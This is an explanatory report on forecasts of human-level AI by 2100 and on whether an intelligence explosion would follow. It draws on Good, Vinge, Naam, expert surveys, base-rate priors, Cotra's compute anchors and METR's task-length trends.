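# Human-Level AI by 2100 and the Case Against a Sudden Intelligence Explosion

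## The two questions and the terms they use

Human-level artificial intelligence, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI helps build better AI, and each round of progress makes the next come faster. This report asks whether human-level AI will exist by 2100 and whether it would set off an intelligence explosion. A person can sensibly answer yes to the first question and no to the second. People confuse the two because those who made the idea famous presented them together.

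### Good and Vinge

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one.

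The argument starts with a machine well above human level, so Good needed to explain how we would get there. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since making human brains the usual way is easier. Good agreed that a human-level machine would not be worth the money, but thought it "fairly probable" that an ultraintelligent one could be built for twice the cost. He gave no derivation for this claim, though his argument depends heavily on it.

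Good also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong, but this does little damage to his argument, which doesn't depend on dates. The argument also doesn't specify how fast the machines improve, so its premises fit a series of shrinking improvements just as well as a runaway. Suppose the first machine has an intelligence of 1, its successor adds a half, the next adds a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, but none ever reaches 2.

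The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the idea of speed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast mostly on steady improvements in computer hardware. Once minds smarter than ours were driving progress, he argued, they would create still smarter ones "on a still-shorter time scale", and the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye". He called this the Singularity, a point past which our existing models of the world stop working.

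Vinge supports his claim about speed with an analogy. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out on living animals. Humans run the trials in their heads, thousands of times faster, and machines could run them faster still. The analogy works well for problems where thinking is the slow part, but it doesn't help much where the slow part is building a chip factory or waiting for an experiment to finish. Vinge also accepted that the change he described might never happen. If brains are far more powerful computers than most people assume, hardware progress could stall before any machine "woke up".

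### Four claims that travel together

A reader who comes away from Good and Vinge convinced has probably accepted four separate things:

1. Human-level AI arrives by 2100.
2. AI speeds up AI research.
3. The speed-up sustains itself, so that each round of improvement brings the next one sooner.
4. The whole process, from about human level to far beyond it, takes days or weeks.

People who discuss these matters call the last one a hard takeoff, or FOOM.

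Each can be true without the next. Suppose a laboratory in 2080 finishes a system that can do any skilled person's desk work, but one copy costs as much to run as a hundred salaries. Human-level AI would have arrived, but the laboratory would keep hiring human researchers because they are cheaper. This is Bowden's objection again. The cost gap might close, since computing costs tend to fall, but that could take years.

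If the system then becomes cheap, research could run ten times as fast, and the field would cover ten years of progress in one. Progress could still slow down again as the easy ideas run out and each further gain takes more work than the last. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, repeats two terms for the possible outcomes: a "software singularity", in which each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before, and a "software fizzle", in which each doubling takes longer. A fizzle can still be alarming. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on these feedback loops, points out that a tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year and bring many of the dangers of an explosion, even if the shape of the growth curve did not change.

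The process could also feed itself slowly. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes four years to build, and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the second takes three years and the third two and a quarter. That is still an intelligence explosion, but the first three generations take more than nine years, which gives governments time to hold a couple of elections and pass many laws.

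How fast such a process could go depends on the generation time, which is the time one full round of self-improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives examples ranging from decades to design a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, to months to design a better training process, to seconds to rewrite the software scaffold around a finished model. The quick rounds affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and the paper predicts that they will soon run out of improvements if nothing else changes. For a takeoff to happen within weeks, nearly all of the gain would have to come from these quick rounds.

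The claims don't have to come true in order, either. AI already speeds up some AI research, and did so well before any AI could be called human-level. The same paper lists AI that found better training algorithms in 2016, a faster way to multiply matrices in 2022, and, by 2026, was writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. It calls all of this recursive self-improvement, a term it applies even when humans still do almost all the work. By that definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening, but whether it will lead to an intelligence explosion remains open.

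William Hertling's *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (2014) compares the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying a series of poorly known probabilities. By the same method, someone who gave each of the four claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give all four together a chance of about 41%.

### What counts as human-level

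AI improves at different rates on different tasks. A program can beat every living chess player and still be unable to book a train ticket. So a system won't become human-level in every respect on a single day, and anyone predicting when human-level AI will arrive has to choose a threshold first.

One way to judge whether AI has reached human level is to list the tasks people do at work and ask whether a machine does each as well as a person. Another is to ask whether an employer could hand over a whole occupation to machines. These tests can give different results even though a job is made up of tasks. An AI might reconcile a firm's accounts, sort its invoices and draft its tax return, each as well as a professional. The firm could still need its bookkeeper, who remembers that one supplier bills twice every March and knows which manager will admit to losing a receipt. A task list leaves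 out whatever is hard to write down. The occupation test can understate what machines can do, because laws and customers' preferences can keep people in jobs that a machine could do well. Surveys of AI researchers have used both wordings, and the predicted dates were decades apart.

Researchers also disagree about what they would be measuring. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. By that standard, a system could pass every test on the list and still rank low if it needed an enormous amount of training to do so. The paper also raises doubts about the time horizon, a popular measure that gives the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate (usually 50%). A system's time horizon could in principle become infinite while the system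 still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job.

Even a perfect ranking of minds by intelligence would not show how much more intelligent one mind is than another. The paper notes that computer chess has improved roughly linearly when measured by rating. The same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nobody has established which measure is the right one, so "twice as intelligent" has no settled meaning, yet arguments about an intelligence explosion often rely on such phrases.

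### Naam and Branwen

Ramez Naam is a technologist and science fiction writer who spent thirteen years at Microsoft. In early 2014 he wrote two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. In the first, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he says he fully believes that people can build minds in machines. He thinks it will be harder than many expect, partly because companies have little reason to want sentient machines. He sets the standard at sentience, though a machine might do nearly all intellectual work without it. He calls the hard takeoff "almost certainly wrong" because he thinks the difficulty of designing a better mind probably grows faster than the mind's abilities, so each round of self-improvement yields less than the last.

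In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen replies that we can infer very little from limits of this kind about what an AI could do in the world, and that an intelligence explosion that stops well above human ability can still matter enormously.

Both accept that machines could match human intelligence. The dispute is therefore entirely about the gap in Good's argument, namely whether a series of ever better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion or level off, and whether levelling off would be reassuring. To follow the dispute, a reader needs a little of the theory that Naam borrowed.

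### How work grows with the size of a problem

Computational complexity is the study of how the amount of computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For example, finding a particular name in a list of N names can require reading all N entries. Comparing every name with every name takes N squared comparisons. Checking every possible group of names takes 2 to the N steps, because each name is either in the group or out of it.

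| Size N | N steps | N squared steps | 2 to the N steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | about 1 million |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 80 | 80 | 6,400 | about 1.2 million billion billion |

It helps to turn the table round and ask what a better computer buys. Here is the largest problem each method can finish, first with a million steps and then with a million times as many:

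| Work needed | With a million steps | With a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| N | N = 1 million | N = 1 trillion |
| N squared | N = 1,000 | N = 1 million |
| 2 to the N | N = about 20 | N = about 40 |

In the bottom row, a computer a million times as powerful handles only twenty more names. This is the intuition behind Naam's case. He notes that the computing power chemists get per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. He then applies the idea to minds, letting N stand for a level of intelligence instead of the length of a list. He presents that step as an analogy, and complexity theory does not justify it.

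The growth rates leave out constant factors, so two programs can both need work proportional to N squared while one runs a thousand times faster. They also often describe the worst case, the work needed on the hardest possible inputs, though the average case, the work needed on typical inputs, may matter more in practice. Gwern gives the example of sorting a list. Quicksort can need about N squared steps if the list arrives in an unlucky order. Merge sort has a better worst case, but Quicksort is usually faster.

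The term "NP-hard" also comes up often in this debate. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, where "quickly" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of N. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Nobody knows a fast method that always works for any NP-hard problem, and nobody has proved that none exists. The term compares a problem's difficulty with that of other problems, so it does not mean "takes 2 to the N steps". It also describes the worst case, so many particular cases may still be solvable. Gwern cites a solved travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities.

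### Exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity

The remaining vocabulary concerns the shape of progress over time. In ordinary speech "exponential" means very fast. In mathematics it means that a quantity always takes the same time to double. Compare three technologies that all take two years over their first doubling:

| Doubling | Same wait each time | Each wait half the last | Each wait twice the last |
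|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | year 2 | year 2 | year 2 |
| 2nd | year 4 | year 3 | year 6 |
| 3rd | year 6 | year 3.5 | year 14 |
| 4th | year 8 | year 3.75 | year 30 |
| 5th | year 10 | year 3.875 | year 62 |

With equal waits, the quantity grows exponentially. After t years it is 2 to the power t/2, which becomes enormous but is finite on every date. With doubling waits, the quantity is 1 + t/2, so it grows in a straight line. With halving waits, it is 4/(4 − t). Infinitely many doublings occur before year 4, when the formula divides by zero. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

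The halving example goes back to a 1985 model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* retells. If AI researchers run on computers and their work doubles the speed of computers, each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast and halves the wait for the next. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", but minds that build better minds on ever shorter time scales would improve faster than exponentially, as in Solomonoff's model.

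Growth can also fall between these two cases. A quantity can outgrow every exponential, doubling in less and less time, without becoming infinite at any finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that a self-sustaining process would normally grow this way, because each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time. Only a finite number of rounds can then happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. It also expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects a quantity to actually become infinite. If an equation has a singularity at some date, it must stop describing the world before then.

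## Surveys and forecasting panels on human-level AI by 2100

In the spring of 2026, the median AI expert on a large forecasting panel gave an 80% chance that human-level AI will exist before 2100. The median superforecaster also gave 80%. Superforecasters are people who did unusually well in earlier contests to predict world events, and they don't necessarily have special knowledge of AI.

The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month the institute surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters. This wave ran from 20 April to 11 May.

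### What the panel predicted

The institute defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This is a demanding test. A system that beat top accountants, programmers and editors but only matched an average tax lawyer would fail it. So would a system that beat everyone but cost a hundred salaries to run, the situation Bowden had in mind. The test doesn't require physical work, though, such as plumbing or surgery.

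The panellists also estimated when AGI would arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

It is easy to misread these dates as saying that experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050. They leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century at all. To get rough overall odds, multiply each figure by 80%:

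| By the end of | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

On these numbers, the overall probability of human-level AI reaches 50% in about 2057. The experts also think it is as likely to arrive in the 34 years after 2065 as in the 13 years to 2039.

The multiplication is only approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose a panel has three members. Ana gives a 100% chance that AGI will arrive this century, and a 90% chance that it will arrive by 2050 if it arrives this century. Ben's answers are 80% and 20%, and Carla's are 40% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each person's own two answers gives 90%, 16% and 20%, so the true median for 2050 is 20%. With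 other answers, the product of the medians can be too low instead. The error disappears if the panellists who think AGI more likely also always expect it sooner. That is probably true of many real panellists, so the table shouldn't be far off.

### A forecast about a vote

The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists, rather than asking directly whether it will exist.

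The blogger titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* examines a similar question from the panel's first wave. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, describe AI progress as "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The figure was a predicted share of votes, not a probability, and the institute corrected the wording after titotal and another critic complained. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

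The question about AGI avoids that mistake because it asks for a probability. But it still asks for a forecast about a vote, which, as titotal points out, mixes a belief about the world with a belief about the voters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that the panel would recognise it 90% of the time if it happened and wrongly announce it 20% of the time if it didn't. Their chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, well above the 23% they give to rapid progress itself.

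For an event that people think likely, a forecast of the vote instead understates the event's probability. With the same error rates, a panellist who gives an 80% chance of a vote that AGI exists must think there is about an 86% chance that it will exist. The vote may also come later than AGI itself, because experts may argue for years before most of them accept that AGI has arrived. The median of 2050 is therefore a forecast of when they will agree, and AGI could arrive earlier.

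The institute asks panellists to predict the panel's vote because it wants to score their forecasts, and a vote has a definite result. People may still be arguing in 2060 about whether some system counts as AGI. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind LEAP, also argued that the method helps with stubborn panellists, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful prediction of what colleagues will say. But, as titotal replies, two people can give the same answer for opposite reasons. One may trust the panel and think the event has a 50% chance, while the other is sure about the event and thinks the panel votes at random. titotal would ask for their beliefs about the event and the panel separately.

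For the chance by 2100, the wording probably matters little. If a system had been outperforming nearly every office worker for twenty years at a tolerable price, most experts would find it hard to deny. (Few of today's panellists will be around to vote in 2099, but that is a problem for the scorekeepers.)

### All tasks and all occupations

Wording had a much larger effect in the surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues during the previous year. About 15% of those invited took part.

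One group of 1,714 researchers estimated when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group of 774 estimated when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. The survey team asked both groups to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The team then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

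| Question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

So respondents think human-level AI by 2100 is likely when asked about tasks, but less likely than not when asked about occupations. The two tests can give different results, as with the bookkeeper, but it is hard to explain a gap of about seventy years that way.

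The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for full automation of occupations exceeded sixty years in all three survey rounds. In the first round, which drew 352 researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) reported a forecast of 122 years until full automation of occupations, much later than the forecast for tasks.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the task question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupation group also first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't. Some people may also have answered about adoption despite the instructions. When naming a job that would be among the last to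 be automated, the AI researchers surveyed chose computer and mathematical occupations more often than any other kind, ahead of science, health care and management.

Even the format of the question affected the forecasts. Some people received a probability, such as 50%, and estimated the number of years. Others received a number of years and estimated the probability. For the task question, the first group put a 50% chance at 17 years, and the second group put it at 34. Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight to arrive at the date of 2047.

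The results are also hard to reconcile with LEAP's. The AI Impacts task question required AI to do every task, including physical work, more cheaply than people, whereas LEAP required only 90% of tasks, exempted physical work, and allowed up to five times the human price. The AI Impacts respondents also answered two and a half years earlier, before much of the recent progress. Yet they gave even odds of AI passing this harder test by 2047, about ten years earlier than LEAP's figures imply. The assumption of undisrupted science may explain part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from who answered and how the organisers worded the question, which is a good reason not to compare dates across surveys as if they measured the same thing.

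Comparing rounds of the same survey is safer. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for "every task" moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. Over the next year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, it moved thirteen years earlier, and the date for "every occupation" moved 48 years earlier. Researchers were clearly reacting to progress they had been slow to expect.

### Would an explosion follow?

AI Impacts also asked respondents how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that in less than five years this loop could make progress more than ten times as fast. The median answer in 2016, 2022 and 2023 was "about even chance", defined as 41% to 60%.

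Other questions asked what would happen after machines could do every task. These are the median answers:

| Outcome | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress 2 years later | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress 30 years later | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years later | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans 30 years later | 50% | 60% | 60% |

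These estimates limit the probability that a respondent can consistently give to a hard takeoff, although none of them describes one directly. Anything that happens within weeks also happens within two years, so a researcher who gives a 10% chance that AI will be vastly better than humans after two years can't consistently give more than 10% to its getting there in weeks. At least half of the respondents gave the two-year outcome a chance of 10% or less.

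Answers about an intelligence explosion barely changed, while the expected date of human-level AI moved thirteen years earlier. Researchers evidently treat the two questions as separate, and news about chatbots changed their minds about only the date. Many may also have had no firm view about an explosion and chosen the middle answer, which would have kept the results just as stable.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried a more precise question in a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5. It asked whether "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with gains from better algorithms, would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would mean AI progress at three times its earlier pace. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need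 only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

The eight AI forecasting experts gave a threefold speed-up by 2029 a median chance of 20%, and the ten superforecasters gave it 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI was already doing better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, and the experts' to 20.5%. The experts thought the speed-up more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some of the superforecasters remained much more sceptical. With eighteen participants, replacing a couple of people could have changed any of these medians.

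### Inside and outside the companies

The reasons behind forecasts can matter more than the numbers that surveys collect. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

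Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Doubts about explosive growth were much more common, and 16 interviews included some scepticism on technical grounds. Interviewees brought up limits on computing power in 11 interviews and limits on data in five. Fifteen people separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them described the bottleneck as judgment, since a machine can produce any number of ideas but someone has to tell which ones are good.

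The 16 sceptical interviews can't all be counted as predictions against an explosion, since a person can see a serious obstacle and still expect AI to get past it. One company researcher thought the all-or-nothing picture was wrong because AI was already contributing to research and would gradually contribute more. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion a little confusingly, as each generation of AI arriving faster than the last, "resulting in exponential growth", although such growth would be faster than exponential.

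The clearest division was between companies and universities. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance. But one professor, who described AI searching through the many design choices behind a model, saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

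Each side had explanations for the other's views. People with company experience said they had repeatedly seen confident objections turn out to be false. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises about AI, and one said that raising the subject of an intelligence explosion could get you called a crackpot. Several people noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptics added that the companies have investors to impress. These pressures push in opposite directions, and the interviews can't show which side they mislead more. Field and colleagues also chose their participants deliberately, not at random, heard back from only a fraction of the 182 people they invited, and had one person devise the categories for sorting the answers. Their counts are therefore more useful as a guide to the arguments than as an estimate of how many researchers hold each view.

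*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, found a similar gap between US adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models and published the study in October. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

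*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. It reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now, so they disagree mostly about how fast things will change. Experience may explain some of this disagreement. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Someone whose work has sped up fourfold has a reason to expect further gains. But a staff member may also write code, which AI does unusually well, and works for a company that benefits if the forecast comes true.

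Neither group was asked about human-level AI. A machine could make a discovery worth a Nobel Prize and still be bad at most office jobs. The survey does show how much a forecast can depend on who is asked, even when the respondents agree about the present.

### How well have forecasters done?

Past forecasts offer one way to choose between these groups. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. On AI, the participants had badly underestimated what was coming. The table gives the average chance that each group had assigned to what then happened:

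| Result that AI reached by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Four such surprises in the same direction look more like a bias than bad luck, although they aren't independent, since the same few years of progress in language models produced all of them. The participants were too optimistic about clean energy, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast had green hydrogen at $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

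Forecasts about mathematics seem to have moved earlier since 2023. Researchers in that year's AI Impacts survey put even odds on AI solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, by about 2050. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Part of the difference may be due to the panel's question also counting substantial help.

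Some later forecasts have been more accurate than those made in 2022. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that one group's predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue. The group's median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Its record for 2025 may not be enough reason to trust people who expect human-level AI soon over other forecasters.

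In two studies, forecasters' short-term accuracy had little relation to their long-term views. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The later group had a small advantage that could easily be chance. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether a machine with those scores is close to doing a whole job. The 2022 tournament also found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and long-term views on the dangers of AI and other technologies.

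Surveying more researchers would give a more precise estimate of their average view, but they could all still be wrong. According to Murphy and colleagues, about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so even if we knew which expert to believe, that expert would still be unsure. Similar forecasts can also hide disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes panellists who gave similar forecasts for deeply different reasons.

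These weaknesses only modestly undermine the forecast of human-level AI by 2100. The panel's figure of 80% leaves room for its dates to slip by decades, and forecasters' known errors about AI have mostly been underestimates of progress. If anything, those errors are a reason to go somewhat above 80%, though a record of a few years is too short to justify much precision about the next seventy-three.

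Forecasts of an intelligence explosion have no comparable track record. Most describe what would happen after human-level AI arrives, so nobody can score them yet. METR's pilot question about a threefold speed-up is due to be resolved at the start of 2029.

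## Forecasts from base rates, brain comparisons and capability trends

Surveys record what people believe about human-level AI but usually not their reasoning. A published calculation is easier to challenge because anyone can change an input and see how much it affects the answer.

### Counting the years of failure

The simplest calculation uses only the fact that people have tried for decades to build human-level AI and haven't succeeded. It applies a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to work out how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

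To apply the rule to AI, suppose that every year of research has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what it is. Before the first year, every value from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. After n years of failure, the chance of failing again the next year is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

AI research began as a field at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956, so by 2026 it had 70 years of failure behind it and 74 years left until 2100. The chance of failure is 71/72 in the next year, 72/73 in the year after, and so on. The chance of failing every year until 2100 is therefore:

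71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 × … × 144/145 = 71/145, or about 49%

That leaves a 51% chance of human-level AI by 2100.

The answer sounds reasonable, but it rests on the absurd assumption that the odds of success are even in the first year, when n is 0. Counting in months instead of years raises the chance of success in that year to 92%. The forecast for 2100 hardly changes, though, because after a long run of failures it depends almost entirely on how much time has passed and how much is left, and here the two are nearly equal.

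Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, kept Laplace's arithmetic but started from a much lower first-year chance. With a chance of 1 in 300, the chance of another failure after n failures is (n + 299)/(n + 300). The same cancelling gives 369/443, or 83%, for failure all the way to 2100, so the chance of success is 17%. Other starting points give other answers:

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance by 2100, after 70 years of failure |
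|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |

Davidson chose the range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 by considering similar cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build and inventions that transform work and society. He describes these choices as highly subjective.

He also questioned whether to count calendar years, since a year in which ten thousand people work on AI ought to count for more than a year in which fifty do. So he made versions of the calculation that count growth in total research effort, or in the computing power behind the largest AI systems. Both were growing quickly, so these versions count more attempts in the coming years. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% when counting years, 8% when counting research effort and 15% when counting computing power. He gave each of the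 three versions a starting weight of 30%, put the last 10% on AGI being impossible, and adjusted the weights for the failures so far. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100, with a plausible range for 2100 of 5% to 35%.

Davidson asked what you should believe if you had been isolated since 1956 and knew only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. You would not know whether the best AI could barely play draughts or had just proved a famous conjecture. The rule therefore counts each year without AGI as evidence against its arriving soon, even if AI has made great progress. Applied to a pregnancy, the same rule would make a birth seem less likely with each passing day. Davidson meant his figure as a starting point to be revised in light of other evidence, and in 2026 there is a great deal of it.

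His calculation is still useful against people who treat seventy years of failure as proof that AGI is far away. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, there was an 81% chance of seventy failures in a row, so they are very weak evidence.

### Comparing computers with brains

Another approach is to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs and when somebody will be able to afford it. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, built the best-known model of this kind in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

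Cotra assumed that the brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, which adds up to about 10^24 over the first billion seconds of life, or by about age 32. This is her lowest starting figure for the computation needed to train a human-level AI. Her highest is 10^41, a rough count of the operations in all animal nervous systems since neurons first evolved, which would apply if researchers had to repeat evolution's whole search. She put most of her weight on figures in between. These assume an artificial neural network that needs about as much computing power to run as a brain, and they estimate the computation needed to train it from how much data such networks need.

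She then projected when a developer could afford each amount, given cheaper hardware, more efficient algorithms and bigger budgets. As a simplified example, suppose training needs 10^34 operations with the algorithms of 2020. GPT-3, one of that year's largest language models, took about 3 × 10^23. The gap is a factor of about 30 billion, or 35 doublings. If hardware and algorithms each supply one doubling every two and a half years, and budgets supply one every two years, the gap closes at 1.3 doublings a year. That takes 27 years, until 2047.

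Cotra's full model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050 and nearly 80% by 2100. The figure for 2100 depends surprisingly little on which brain comparison is used. Even the evolutionary figure of 10^41 is only 58 doublings away from GPT-3, and hardware and algorithms improving at the rates above would reach it by about 2093 with no growth in budgets. The forecast depends more on whether such rates can last for seventy years, and Cotra assumed that progress in hardware, algorithms and budgets would eventually level off.

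The main objection is that brains and computers work so differently that we can learn almost nothing about what one needs by studying what the other needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), noting that the roboticist Hans Moravec had compared computers with brains in 1988 and predicted human-level AI around 2010. The Wright brothers couldn't have worked out how much fuel to carry from how much an albatross eats. The objection is strong against the low and middle figures but weaker against the evolutionary one, because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and researchers should be able to do at least as well with the same amount of search.

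In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she now had a lower threshold in mind, AI good enough to automate AI research. By 2026 she was working at METR and forecasting the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

### Extending the trend in task length

METR's time horizon puts easy and hard tests on a single scale, the time each task takes a person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. Each model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results, and the task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. The horizon for an 80% success rate is about five times shorter, so a model that completes half of hour-long tasks completes 80% of tasks that take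 about twelve minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised the measurements in January, puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reached five hours and twenty minutes. How fast the trend is going depends on where you start counting. The last column below shows what each rate would make of Opus 4.5's horizon after one year:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year after Opus 4.5 |
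|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

METR published its next big update a year after Opus 4.5. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models on a new suite with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is close to the middle row of the table.

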